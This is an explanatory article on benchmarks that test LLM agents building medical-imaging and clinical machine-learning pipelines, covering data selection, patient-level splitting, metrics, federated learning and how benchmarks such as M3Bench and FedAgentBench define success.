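# Benchmarks for language-model agents that build clinical machine-learning pipelines

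## What does an agent do when it builds a clinical machine-learning pipeline?

A clinical machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw medical data into a trained model and its predictions. Building one means finding suitable data, cleaning it, setting some cases aside for testing, converting the images into a form that a neural network accepts, training the network, measuring its errors and delivering its output in an agreed format. Data scientists and engineers normally do this by hand. Researchers have recently begun to give the job to LLM agents, and have built benchmarks to measure how well the agents do it. An LLM agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools, running code and reading the results until it finishes the task.

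Software has automated parts of this work for years. General-purpose packages such as AutoGluon and AutoKeras search over model types and settings. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Machine Learning with Evidence-based Planning* (2026) discusses newer systems that replace this search with a language model that reads a description of the task and writes the training code. Several of these systems target medical data.

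The usual argument for going further is a shortage of skilled people. Saha, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *FedAgentBench*, point out that many hospitals hold valuable data but cannot afford data scientists or machine-learning engineers, especially in rural areas and in low- and middle-income countries. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *M3Builder*, add that clinicians know their field but often cannot write the code. Neither group measured this shortage, though the claim is hardly controversial. Another argument is speed. Moris and Orlando (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?*, supervised a coding agent on four medical-imaging tasks, including a skin-lesion challenge, and needed two to seven days from the first training run to the final model.

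### The agent, its scaffold and its tools

A user might ask an agent to "build a model that detects skin cancer in dermatoscope images", which are taken with a lit magnifier that shows structures just below the surface of the skin. A language model on its own can only reply with text. To act on the request, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it roles, tools, memory and a search procedure. *SIA* (2026) uses the term for every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output, including the standing instructions that frame each task.

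The model acts through tool calls, which are short structured texts that name a function and its inputs, such as a file to open. Scaffold code parses each call, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next call. Feng and colleagues gave their agents eight tools, which cover nearly everything an agent does in a pipeline. Six of them are for listing, reading, copying, writing and editing files and running scripts. The other two preview folders and files that are too large for the model to read in full. A preview of a spreadsheet, for example, returns the first five rows and the row count.

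An agent that builds a clinical machine-learning pipeline produces a model rather than reading a scan or answering a medical question itself. *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's output as a complete package of code, trained weights, prediction files, validation scores and a record that lets someone else check how they were produced. The agent need not look at any images itself, and Feng and colleagues leave visual processing to future work. An error in the pipeline can affect every prediction the finished model makes, so the agent's mistakes reach further than an error in reading one scan.

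Much of the code depends on the modality, the kind of image or record. A dermatoscope image is an ordinary flat colour picture. CT and MRI scans are usually 3D volumes, made of stacked slices, in which the physical spacing between points matters. A digitised pathology slide is also flat but can have billions of pixels, so software has to cut it into tiles.

### Choosing and cleaning the data

An agent starts by reading data cards, which are text descriptions of datasets that give their modality, labels, size and source. Feng and colleagues published the log of a run that began with a request for a model to diagnose disease from 3D chest CT. The agent read one file of descriptions and picked a dataset called CC-CCII, explaining that one alternative was suited to outlining regions in images rather than diagnosis, and another contained 2D X-rays. It then passed the dataset's location and folder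 layout to the agents that handled the later steps. For the skin request, an agent might pick HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermatoscope images in seven diagnostic categories.

The request does not define "skin cancer", which is not one of the seven categories, so the agent has to decide which categories count. Melanoma and basal cell carcinoma clearly do. But one category combines actinic keratoses, which are precancerous, with intraepithelial carcinoma, an early cancer confined to the top layer of the skin. *Less Is More* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a conventional pipeline on HAM10000, gives counts that put the cancer share at about 16% without that category and 20% with it. The code would run without error either way, but the two models would detect different sets of conditions.

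To clean the data, the agent lists the folders, opens some samples, writes a script that removes or repairs bad items, and runs it. HAM10000 needs little cleaning because its makers reviewed it by hand. *The HAM10000 dataset* (2018) describes how they removed blurred pictures and any with identifiable content such as jewellery or tattoos, but kept pictures with visible hairs. Truong and colleagues still found and dropped two images whose lesion outlines covered the entire picture. Hospital folders are rarely this tidy, so Saha and colleagues imitated them by mixing text notes, spreadsheets, duplicates and images of the wrong modality into their test data. The agent has to remove these files and sort the rest into one folder per class.

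### Splitting by patient

Next the agent divides the cases into training, validation and test sets. It uses the training set to fit the model, the validation set to help choose between versions of the model, and the test set only at the end. To make the split, the agent reads the metadata table, then writes and runs a short script that produces index files listing the images in each set. This step is perhaps the easiest to get running, but also the easiest to get wrong, because all images of one patient must go into the same set. Otherwise the model can score well on the test by matching images to patients in the training data, which is a form of data leakage.

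This error is easy to make with HAM10000 because about a quarter of its lesions appear in two or more photographs. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, counted 7,470 distinct lesions in its 10,015 images. In DermaMNIST, a popular low-resolution version of the dataset, they found an overlap of 886 images, from 641 lesions, between the training and test sets. Truong and colleagues found the same error in an existing split of the full dataset, where 765 lesions appeared in more than one subset. They made a new split by grouping images by lesion identifier, with 7,006 images for training, 1,504 for validation and 1,503 for testing.

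Grouping by lesion is weaker than grouping by patient, because lesions from one patient can still land in both the training and validation sets. Identifiers can also be wrong. Abhishek and colleagues searched for near-identical images and found 18 pairs showing the same lesion under two different identifiers. The workflow of Moris and Orlando looks for patient, specimen or slide identifiers and splits randomly by image if it finds none, as it did with their skin-lesion dataset, MILK10k. That is a sensible default, but it may inflate the validation score without causing an error in the code.

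### Preprocessing and training

Preprocessing gives the images a uniform shape. Truong and colleagues scaled and padded theirs to 640 by 640 pixels. Many pipelines also standardise the pixel intensities. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), which also uses HAM10000, does so with the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. An agent writes these steps into a data loader, a script that feeds images to the model in batches, and runs just the loader to check its output. In the chest CT log, the agent had to edit its loader after the first run and then ran it again successfully.

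That kind of check catches crashes but not poor judgement. Abhishek and colleagues found one such lapse in DermaMNIST, whose makers produced 224-pixel images by enlarging 28-pixel thumbnails instead of shrinking the originals. The resulting files had the right dimensions but very little detail. Extra processing that looks sensible can also lower accuracy. When Truong and colleagues added digital hair removal with contrast enhancement, average accuracy over three training runs fell from 82% to 80%. Leaving out augmentation, the random flips, rotations and colour shifts applied during training, had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 78%.

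The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The small model in *Less Is More* has 2.69 million. Training passes the labelled images through the network repeatedly and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Truong and colleagues allowed up to 300 passes, stopped early if performance on the validation set did not improve for 50 passes, and kept the best version. An agent writes settings like these into a configuration file, launches the training script and reads the log. In the chest CT run, the agent copied a template script, adapted it, and launched it three times, editing the code between attempts, before training succeeded.

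An agent often keeps improving its first working model. Moris and Orlando allowed up to 100 training runs per challenge. Their agent proposed one change at a time where possible, and kept a record of accepted and rejected experiments to guide the next. A person reviewed each stage and launched the runs. In *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025), a benchmark drawn from medical-imaging competitions, agents had 24 hours per task and no human help. Pipelines described as "agent-built" can therefore differ in how much human help the agent had.

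### Scoring the model and delivering its predictions

To validate a model, the agent runs it on held-back images and compares the output with the true labels. The test set of Truong and colleagues contains 167 melanomas among its 1,503 images. Suppose a model flags 200 images as melanoma and is right about 120 of them. Its precision, the share of flagged images that really are melanoma, is 120/200 = 0.60. Its recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of melanomas it finds: 120/167 = 0.72. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

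$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.65$$

Accuracy would be misleading here because ordinary moles make up 1,006 of the 1,503 images. A model that labels every image an ordinary mole would be right 67% of the time but miss every cancer. Many challenges therefore use macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes and gives a rare disease the same weight as a common one.

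Precision and recall also depend on a threshold, the probability above which the model's output counts as "cancer". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on any one threshold because it covers all of them. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

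If the task is to outline the lesion, the usual measure is the Dice score, the overlap between a predicted region *A* and a reference region *B*:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the dermatologist's outline covers 100 pixels, the model's covers 80, and they share 72, the Dice score is (2 × 72)/(100 + 80) = 0.80. A high Dice score is not evidence that the diagnosis is correct. The simplest pipeline in *Less Is More*, which used augmentation and little other processing, reached a Dice score of 0.94 but a macro-F1 of only 0.69. It outlined lesions very well but classified them much less reliably, although the request was to detect cancer.

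In the last step, the agent runs the finished model on test images whose labels it does not have and writes out the results. Kenia and colleagues give their agents a description of the task, labelled training data, unlabelled test data, a sample submission and a local scoring script. The agents must return a table in the same format as the sample, along with image files if the task requires outlines. For the skin request, the table might have one row per image with a probability for each class. Swapped columns or missing rows can give a good model a bad score. Liu and colleagues therefore use a separate reviewer process that checks the validation protocol, the metric calculation and the prediction files before a score can influence the search, and the agents that wrote the code cannot approve their own work.

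### When the images stay in several hospitals

All of this assumes that one machine holds the data, and privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling it. Federated learning gets around the problem by training one model across several sites that share model updates but not patient data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the idea at Google for mobile phones. Each participating site is a client. In every round a central server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains it further on its own data and sends the result back, and the server combines the results. The standard rule, federated averaging, weights each client's model by its number of training examples:

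$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is client $k$'s model after local training, $n_k$ is that client's number of examples, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the $K$ clients taking part.

Suppose hospital A has 900 images and hospital B has 100, so their shares are 0.9 and 0.1. If a weight is 0.20 in A's model and 0.60 in B's, the server sets it to 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.24 in the shared model, where a plain average would give 0.40. The server does the same for every weight. The shared model therefore mostly reflects hospital A's data, and if B has a different camera or mix of patients, those differences have little effect on it.

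Averaging the weights of two neural networks generally does not work. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models from different random starting points, and their average was poor. When both began from the same starting point, the average did better on the full training set than either model alone. This is why the server sends everyone the same model at the start of each round. An update contains no more information than the raw data and usually much less, but it can still compromise privacy. McMahan and colleagues note that in some simple text models an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed, and that attacks on larger networks are harder but still possible.

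The federated version of the skin request requires agents to coordinate as well as do the engineering. In Saha and colleagues' design, a server agent queries each hospital's agent for suitable dermatoscope images and selects the hospitals that will take part. The hospital agents then clean their data locally and harmonise the labels, mapping each site's class names to a shared set, so that "melanoma" becomes "malignant" and "nevus" becomes "benign". Another server agent picks a training algorithm from a library of 40, and the last server agent starts the training. The agents exchange settings, file paths and status signals, while the images stay on each hospital's own machines.

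## What do the benchmarks ask for, and what do they count as success?

Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether LLM agents can build medical-imaging models. M3Bench keeps all the data on one machine, while FedAgentBench spreads it over several simulated hospitals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 94% on M3Bench and between 51% and 57% on FedAgentBench. Interpreting these scores requires knowing what the tasks are, what help the agents receive and which runs count as successes.

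### M3Bench

Feng and colleagues released M3Bench in February 2025, together with M3Builder, the scaffold they tested on it. The benchmark has 14 tasks, each built around one public dataset. Three are organ segmentation (outlining an organ in a scan), four are anomaly detection (such as finding bleeding in the brain), four are disease diagnosis, and three are report generation, in which the finished model writes the text of a radiology report. Eight of the datasets are CT, four are MRI and two are X-ray, counting RadGenome-Brain-MRI as MRI although the benchmark's own table lists it as X-ray. Ten of the 14 are 3D. Each request is a single sentence, such as "please build a model for covid-19/pneumonia classification from 3D chest CT images."

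The agents start with a lot of help: a workspace that holds data cards, code templates and their eight tools. The data cards describe the data and explain how to use it. The card for ADNI, a collection of brain scans for Alzheimer's research, names the two spreadsheet columns that matter and the three labels to keep. It also sets a maximum of 1,000 samples for training and 200 for testing, with balanced classes. A data scientist in a hospital would normally have to work most of this out. Feng and colleagues added made-up cards, written by a GPT model, to make the choice of dataset less obvious.

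The code templates are training programs for the four task types. They include network designs for 2D and 3D images, loss functions (formulas for the error that training reduces) and augmentation. For organ segmentation, the training script already contains the model. Some lines have a comment forbidding changes. The agents therefore spend most of their effort fitting a new dataset to existing code, and relatively little deciding what kind of model to build.

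M3Builder divides the work among four agents. The Task Manager picks the dataset and writes a plan. The Data Engineer splits the data and writes the index files, and the Module Architect writes and tests the data loader. The Model Trainer chooses the training settings, starts training and fixes errors until it succeeds. A run may use up to 100 tool calls, which seems generous, since completed runs in one experiment averaged about 25 to 35.

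A run passes if it trains a model whose performance on the test set falls within an "acceptable range". Feng and colleagues' definition gives no numbers for this range, so readers cannot tell what Dice score or accuracy was enough to pass any task. They ran seven language models five times on each task, or 70 runs per model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 66 runs, which gives the headline figure of 94.29%. It passed every anomaly-detection run but only 13 of 15 in organ segmentation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 90% of its runs and GPT-4o 81%. The other four models did much worse, with 41% for Qwen 2.5 Max, 23% for DeepSeek-V3 and 4.29% for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3.

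M3Builder scores lower in the paper's second results table, where it completed 23 of 28 runs (82.14%). This experiment compared it with other scaffolds and used two runs per task instead of five. The table lists the model only as "Sonnet". According to the appendix, the tests of M3Builder's design used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may account for part of the difference. But the identifier given there for Claude 3.5 Sonnet belongs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, so it is hard to be sure which one ran. Chance could explain the rest of the difference, since five failures in 28 runs is not very different from the seven in 70 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in the main experiment.

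The acceptable range may be lenient. In the same experiment, Feng and colleagues also scored each of the four agents separately, and counted the Model Trainer as successful when it completed training. It did so in 24 of 28 runs, and 23 runs passed overall. If both counts describe the same runs, as the matching totals suggest, only one trained model had a test score outside the range. In practice, an M3Bench pass may mean little more than that training finished.

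### FedAgentBench

Saha and colleagues released FedAgentBench in September 2025. It uses 201 public datasets, sorted by modality into six simulated healthcare environments: 63 of fundus photographs (pictures of the back of the eye), 33 of ultrasound, 32 of X-ray, 28 of MRI, 25 of dermatology images and 20 of histopathology slides. Each client holds one or more datasets, each with its own data card.

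Seven agents carry out the work in four phases. Three handle client selection, one cleans the data, one harmonises the labels, and two handle training. They use 16 tools, and each agent gets only those that suit its role.

The library of 40 algorithms includes federated averaging and many alternatives. Some adapt the shared model to each hospital's patients, some try to learn features that hold across all hospitals, and others have the hospitals share their models' outputs instead of their weights. Saha and colleagues tested 24 language models, 10 proprietary and 14 open, with five runs each. They tested the models under both fine-grained guidance, which lists the steps, and goal-oriented guidance, which gives only the objective. *Helmsman* (2025) contains a smaller federated benchmark, AgentFL-Bench, with 16 tasks written as user requests.

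Saha and colleagues altered the public datasets to make them as untidy as hospital storage. They lowered the resolution of some images and changed the brightness range to imitate different scanners. They also converted files from PNG to formats such as JPEG, BMP and TIFF. A script that looks only for PNG files would miss the converted ones without reporting an error. The stray notes, spreadsheets and system logs are easier to handle, because an agent can delete most of them by file extension without understanding the data.

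Other disturbances are harder to find. In each dataset, the researchers duplicated two to five samples, added two to five images of the wrong body part or modality, and gave two to five samples a false label. An ultrasound image saved as a PNG among skin photographs has a valid extension, so the agent has to check the content. False labels are even harder to find, because an agent that cannot view images would probably have to train a model first and look for cases where the model's predictions disagree with the labels.

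Because the researchers planted these errors, they know the right answer and can score the cleaning exactly. Their detailed measures cover folder structure, duplicates and file formats, but not false labels or images of the wrong modality, so an agent could score well on all three measures and still leave those errors in the training data. The researchers also planted few errors. Five false labels among several thousand images would hardly affect the trained model, and a real archive may well have more.

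Each agent passes or fails its own part of the run. The last agent's test, "training start verification", requires valid configuration files, a training process that begins and a log entry that records the start. It does not measure the accuracy of the resulting model. In the histopathology environment, a model's overall score is the share of passes across seven agents and five runs, or 35 results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 18 of 35 under fine-grained guidance (51.43%) and 20 of 35 under goal-oriented guidance (57.14%).

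Despite this average, at most one run in five could have succeeded from start to finish, because Claude's label-harmonisation agent passed only one run in five.

### From running code to a new hospital

The weakest pass criterion in use is that the code runs. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) introduces Med-AI Bench, which has 19 tasks in six data modalities. One of its measures is the share of experiments that execute successfully. This gives some indication of coding ability, but a pipeline with photographs of the same lesion in both the training and test sets would also run. Human experts and language models also grade the research ideas, and a further review covers the manuscripts, but neither assessment directly tests the trained model.

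FedAgentBench's check that training starts is slightly stronger, although a model that learns nothing would still pass. *FedReady* (2026) describes stricter conditions for starting training. Its agents propose the code that adapts each hospital's data, and the surrounding software uses local evidence and execution checks to decide which hospitals may join. That should catch more data problems before training, but it still doesn't measure accuracy.

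M3Bench nominally adds a test score. How much a test score adds depends on the pass mark. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a different pass mark for each type of task, such as exact correctness, a metric cut-off or a computational baseline.

A baseline makes a score easier to interpret because it shows what a standard method achieves on the same data. *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four coding agents with nnU-Net, a widely used package that configures itself for each segmentation dataset. The agents were given a task description, labelled data and a CPU, but no segmentation package or pretrained weights. On nine 2D tasks, the best agent-built programs had a mean Dice score of 0.602, against 0.605 for nnU-Net trained on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 99% comes from this comparison. The median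 run reached 95%. On four 3D tasks, the best programs reached 85% of nnU-Net's score with neural networks and 88% with classical image processing.

An agent can beat a poor baseline and still produce a model of little clinical use. On a task that involved finding narrowed coronary arteries in X-ray images, the nnU-Net baseline had a Dice score of 0.09 and the best agent-built program 0.15, and neither would be much use to a cardiologist. Another concern is that a language model's training data may have included code for well-known datasets. *Camyla* (2026) therefore uses 31 segmentation datasets that appeared in one journal in 2025. Cao and colleagues drew eight of their 13 tasks from datasets newer than any of their agents' training data. The median 2D run reached 96% of nnU-Net's score on the new datasets and 92% on the older ones, so memorization does not seem to explain the result.

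Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, also compare agents with baselines, on 15 tasks that use patient records instead of images. They rescale each score *m* so that an uninformative prediction, with score $m_0$, gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

$$s = \frac{m - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

An AUROC of 0.75, for example, becomes (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Scores below zero count as zero. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 0.517, compared with 0.487 for simple models with fixed settings, and scored higher on 14 of the 15 tasks. But its calibration error, which measures the gap between predicted and actual risk, was about three times that of the simple models. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk of death will die. A benchmark with a single metric would not have revealed this problem.

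Human competitors are usually harder to beat than a standard package. In ReX-MLE, Kenia and colleagues rank an agent against up to ten of the best human entries in each challenge and convert that rank into a percentile. MLE-bench, a general benchmark built from 75 Kaggle competitions, also allows comparison with human results. *BIABench* (2026) groups ReX-MLE with BioML-bench and BioXArena, two biomedical benchmarks that also score the predictions of agent-trained models on held-out data.

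The strongest criterion is that the model works at a new site. Of the nine benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues compare, including their own, only Auto-MD-bench and BioXArena report external validation. Five of the 15 tasks in Auto-MD-bench test the model on data from a different hospital, patient group or period. Results vary a lot between tasks. Codex predicted deaths in intensive care as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones, but on sepsis its score at a new hospital was only 52% of the usual level. The simple baseline's score fell by the same proportion, so the agent probably did not cause the drop.

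| Pass criterion, weakest first | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The code runs | Med-AI Bench (one of several measures) |
| Training starts | FedAgentBench (final phase) |
| The test score is acceptable | M3Bench; parts of HealthAgentBench |
| The score beats a baseline | Cao and colleagues; Auto-MD-bench; parts of HealthAgentBench |
| The score ranks against human competitors | ReX-MLE; MLE-bench |
| The model works at a new site | Auto-MD-bench (five tasks); BioXArena (in part) |

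The order is only approximate. Each of the first three criteria includes the one before it, because a score requires a trained model and training requires code that runs. The difficulty of the higher criteria depends largely on what the model is compared with. A weak baseline can be easier to beat than a demanding pass mark, and a model with mediocre accuracy can perform just as well at a new hospital.

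*AutoMedBench* (2026) does not fit on the scale because it combines several criteria in one number. The benchmark, run by UC Santa Cruz and NVIDIA, covers tasks such as segmentation, lesion detection and report generation. Half of the overall score comes from the final output and half from how the agent worked. Validation makes up 35% of the second half, planning 25%, setup and inference 15% each, and submission 10%. A language model grades planning, setup and validation. Agents did best at setup and worst at validation. If that pattern holds elsewhere, criteria such as "the code runs" and "training starts" test the part of the job that agents already do best.

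### Why the headline figures cannot be compared

At least three language models appear in both M3Bench and FedAgentBench, and their order is completely reversed:

| Model | M3Bench | FedAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 51–57% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 62–71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 80–94% |

DeepSeek-V3 did far better on FedAgentBench than on the other benchmark. If FedAgentBench were simply harder, all three models should have done worse on it, so something must affect the models differently.

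The pass criteria are unlikely to explain Claude's lower score on FedAgentBench. FedAgentBench requires only that training starts, while M3Bench also requires a finished model with an acceptable score. Averaging over phases should also raise the FedAgentBench figure, because a run that fails in one phase still earns credit for the others. In Feng and colleagues' second experiment, for example, the four agents passed 103 of 112 separate checks (92%), but only 82% of complete runs succeeded. If FedAgentBench were scored like M3Bench, Claude's result would probably be well below 51%.

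FedAgentBench is stricter in one way, because it grades the intermediate work. An agent that leaves duplicates in a folder or maps a label wrongly can fail the phase where the mistake occurs. M3Bench doesn't penalize a similar mistake if the final model still reaches the acceptable range.

The tasks explain part of the gap. Agents in FedAgentBench have to fix planted errors and reconcile labels between hospitals, and M3Bench has neither task. These were among Claude's worst phases. In the histopathology environment under goal-oriented guidance, it passed two of five runs in data cleaning and one of five in label harmonisation. Without those two phases, its score rises from 57% to 68% (17 of 25), still far below 94%. Claude also did badly in FedAgentBench at choosing datasets, a job that looks similar in both benchmarks. M3Bench's Task Manager chose a suitable dataset in all 28 runs of the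 second experiment, but the FedAgentBench hospital agent that reads data cards passed only two of five. The hospital agent's job is somewhat harder, because it has to return every matching dataset and leave out the rest, while the Task Manager picks just one.

The scaffold could account for much of the remaining difference. When Feng and colleagues ran other scaffolds on M3Bench with "Sonnet" as the model, the agent from MLAgentBench, an earlier general benchmark, completed none of its 28 runs. Four coding assistants completed between 32% and 39%, and M3Builder completed only 39% when a single agent did all the work. These differences between scaffolds are as large as the gap between the two benchmarks. The comparison probably favours M3Builder because it was designed for these tasks, whereas the assistants worked from one long prompt and some needed a person to confirm their actions.

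Auto-MD-bench offers a more even comparison. Zhou and colleagues ran four scaffolds with the same language model and found average scores from 0.355 to 0.518. When they ran Codex with different language models, scores ranged only from 0.517 to 0.520. Part of the gap between scaffolds comes from how they count invalid submissions. The lowest-scoring scaffold, AI Scientist v2, produced 12 in 45 runs, and its average rises to 0.467 without them. *BIABench* cites a similar finding from BiomniBench, a benchmark of biomedical data analysis, where scores changed more between scaffolds than between model generations.

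A scaffold can also suit one model better than another, which would help to explain the reversed order. Feng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 was unreliable at calling tools, and M3Builder depends on tool calls at every step. They also chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the tests of their own design, so their prompts may suit Claude models better. Saha and colleagues used different prompts and tools. They also accessed their models through outside services and may have used another version of DeepSeek-V3. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the same scaffold and model versions on both sets of tasks and apply one pass criterion, which neither group did.

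## Can agents pick datasets that fit the imaging modality and the task?

The better language models can usually pick suitable datasets if each dataset has an accurate written description. Weaker models often choose badly and have offered ultrasound images for a pathology task. Real archives tend to have less complete descriptions than the benchmarks do, so the scores probably overstate how well an agent would choose data in a hospital.

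### The conditions a dataset has to meet

A suitable dataset must have the right imaging modality, show the right part of the body, support the right type of task (such as classification or segmentation), have labels that fit the request, and have a licence that allows the intended use. Failing any one of these requirements rules a dataset out, whereas in an ordinary search a result that matches most of the query may still be useful. For example, breast ultrasound images labelled benign or malignant are no use for building a breast cancer classifier for pathology slides, even though the body part, task type and labels all match.

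A dataset can show the right organ in the right modality and still not suit the task. *FedReady* tested site selection for four tasks on 39 retinal datasets from FedAgentBench's list. Only six were suitable for outlining the optic cup (the hollow at the centre of the optic disc), eight for outlining the disc itself, and ten for diagnosing glaucoma. For each task, at least 29 of the datasets were therefore unsuitable.

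A dataset labeled for one task can sometimes be used for another, because software can derive some kinds of labels from others. Eight sites in *FedReady* converted outlines of the optic disc into the boxes that a detection model needs. But outlines of malignant lesions can't supply the benign examples that a classifier needs. An agent therefore has to work out which labels it could derive from a dataset, rather than rely on the words "segmentation" or "classification" in its data card.

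The benchmarks neglect licences more than any other condition, and an agent could get full marks on M3Bench or FedAgentBench with data it had no right to use. The data cards in M3Bench have three fields, for the dataset's name, description and location, and the published examples don't mention a licence. Saha and colleagues list regulatory compliance among the things that FedAgentBench does not simulate. People who assemble medical datasets do check licences. For example, *M3CoTBench* (2026), a test of medical image understanding that draws on 55 public datasets, excludes any with usage restrictions or "no derivatives" terms.

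### How the agents choose

In FedAgentBench, three agents select the datasets. A server agent extracts the modality and task from the user's request and sends a query to every hospital. At each hospital, a client agent called C1 compares the query with the local data card and returns only the matching datasets, if any. Another server agent collects the replies and decides which hospitals proceed to data cleaning. Saha and colleagues wrote the data cards from each dataset's original publication, repository or website.

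In M3Builder, the Task Manager alone selects the dataset, after reading all the data cards in a single file. Feng and colleagues instruct it to choose exactly one dataset, based mainly on the description, and to explain its choice, but they allow it to return nothing if no dataset fits. Although some of the cards were made up, it chose correctly in all 28 runs. It used two tool calls or fewer on average and under 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The agent that prepared the data used between 66,000 and 116,000 tokens.

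The Task Manager has an easier job partly because it can compare the alternatives, as it did in the chest CT run. C1 sees only its own hospital's cards and has to decide whether each is good enough. M3Bench also doesn't test whether an agent can refuse to pick a dataset when none fits, because every task has a matching dataset in the pool.

Reading every data card at once becomes expensive as the pool grows. *Agentic Federated Learning* (2026) compared a language model that received all client descriptions in one prompt with an agent that used tools to filter them. With 50 clients, the agent cost less but misunderstood some client attributes, and it never took training time into account although it had that information. The clients were not hospitals with data cards, but a medical federation of similar size would face the same trade-off.

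Most benchmarks, including the one by Liu and colleagues, give the agent its data, so they don't test whether it can choose a suitable dataset. *UrbanDS* (2026), a paper on agents for city data, discusses an exception called CoDA-Bench. This general benchmark puts coding agents in untidy file systems with hundreds of datasets, and even strong agents struggle to both find the right data and write correct code. Neither M3Bench nor FedAgentBench tests a search on that scale for a single task.

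### Precision and recall in dataset selection

Saha and colleagues score selection by comparing the agent's list with a list of eligible datasets, so precision here is the share of chosen datasets that are eligible, and recall the share of eligible datasets chosen. Suppose a user wants a model that separates benign from malignant breast tissue on pathology slides, and the hospitals hold eight candidate datasets, all of breast:

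| Dataset | Modality | Labels | Licence allows use | Eligible | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Pathology | Benign or malignant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E | Pathology | Eight named tumour types | Yes | Yes | No |
| F | Ultrasound | Benign or malignant | Yes | No | Yes |
| G | Pathology | Outlines of tumours | Yes | No | No |
| H | Pathology | Benign or malignant | No | No | No |

The agent chose five datasets, four of them eligible, so its precision is 4/5 = 0.80. It found four of the five eligible datasets, so its recall is also 4/5 = 0.80, as is its F1 score. One would expect both mistakes from an agent that matches words. The card for F contains "breast", "benign" and "malignant", while the card for E may contain no word for either class, although each tumour type belongs to one of them.

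If the agent had chosen all eight datasets, its precision would have fallen to 5/8 = 0.63 and its recall would have risen to 1, for an F1 score of 0.77, almost the same as before. But missing a dataset only leaves the project with less training data, while including an ultrasound dataset among pathology slides can damage the model unless a later step removes it. F1 weights both kinds of error equally, so it can't show which kind an agent tends to make.

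The scores for skin cancer detection in the dermatology environment vary widely:

| Model | F1 with step-by-step instructions | F1 with only the objective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.33 | 0.35 |

With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4.1 found every eligible dataset (recall 1.00) and included very few wrong ones (precision 0.96). Without the instructions, both figures fell to just under 0.9. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper version, did slightly better in both conditions, so dataset selection doesn't seem to require an especially large model.

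Precision and recall were within 0.12 of each other for all 24 models under both kinds of instruction. Recall divided by precision equals the number of datasets chosen divided by the number eligible, so even the weak models must have chosen roughly the right number, but they often chose the wrong datasets. About a third of Claude's choices were wrong, as were about two thirds of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Asking such an agent to choose fewer or more datasets would probably not help much.

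### Where selection fails

With step-by-step instructions, most of the histopathology failures came from C1, the agent that reads the data card. Each of the 24 models attempted each of the three agent roles five times, for a total of 120 attempts per role. C1 passed only 32, while the server agent that broadcasts the request passed all 120 and the one that makes the final selection passed 100. GPT-4o and nine other models failed all five attempts as C1, and only o3-mini passed all five. C1's total was almost the same, at 31, when the agents were given only the objective.

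Saha and colleagues rank client selection as the easiest of the four phases and label harmonisation as the hardest. That ranking holds for client selection as a whole, but not for C1. In the histopathology environment, agents passed 42 of 120 attempts at label harmonisation, ten more than C1 passed. The two server agents raise the average for client selection because their work is simpler, with one restating a request and the other collecting answers that C1 has already filtered.

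The final server agent also seems to get credit for correctly handling a wrong list. With GPT-4o, it passed all five attempts even though C1, the agent that reads the cards, failed every time. GPT-4o still passed 10 of its 15 selection checks, so a good overall score for this phase is weak evidence that the right hospitals will take part.

GPT-4o's five failures look odd given its F1 score of 0.88 in dermatology. One possible reason is that passing C1 may require a completely correct list, in which case the agent in the worked example would fail despite an F1 score of 0.80. The disease may also matter, because breast cancer appears in collections of pathology slides, ultrasound and X-rays, so there are more datasets that almost fit the task than with skin cancer.

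Saha and colleagues describe two such mistakes. Agents recommended a dataset for outlining malignant lesions when the task was classification, and ultrasound datasets when the task was to detect breast cancer on pathology slides. They attribute these errors to shallow keyword matching and to frequency bias, presumably a tendency to fall back on combinations that were common in the model's training text. On this account, the agent matches "breast cancer" in both texts without first checking the modality. This is plausible, but a few examples can't confirm it. A direct test would use pairs of cards that are identical except for the modality.

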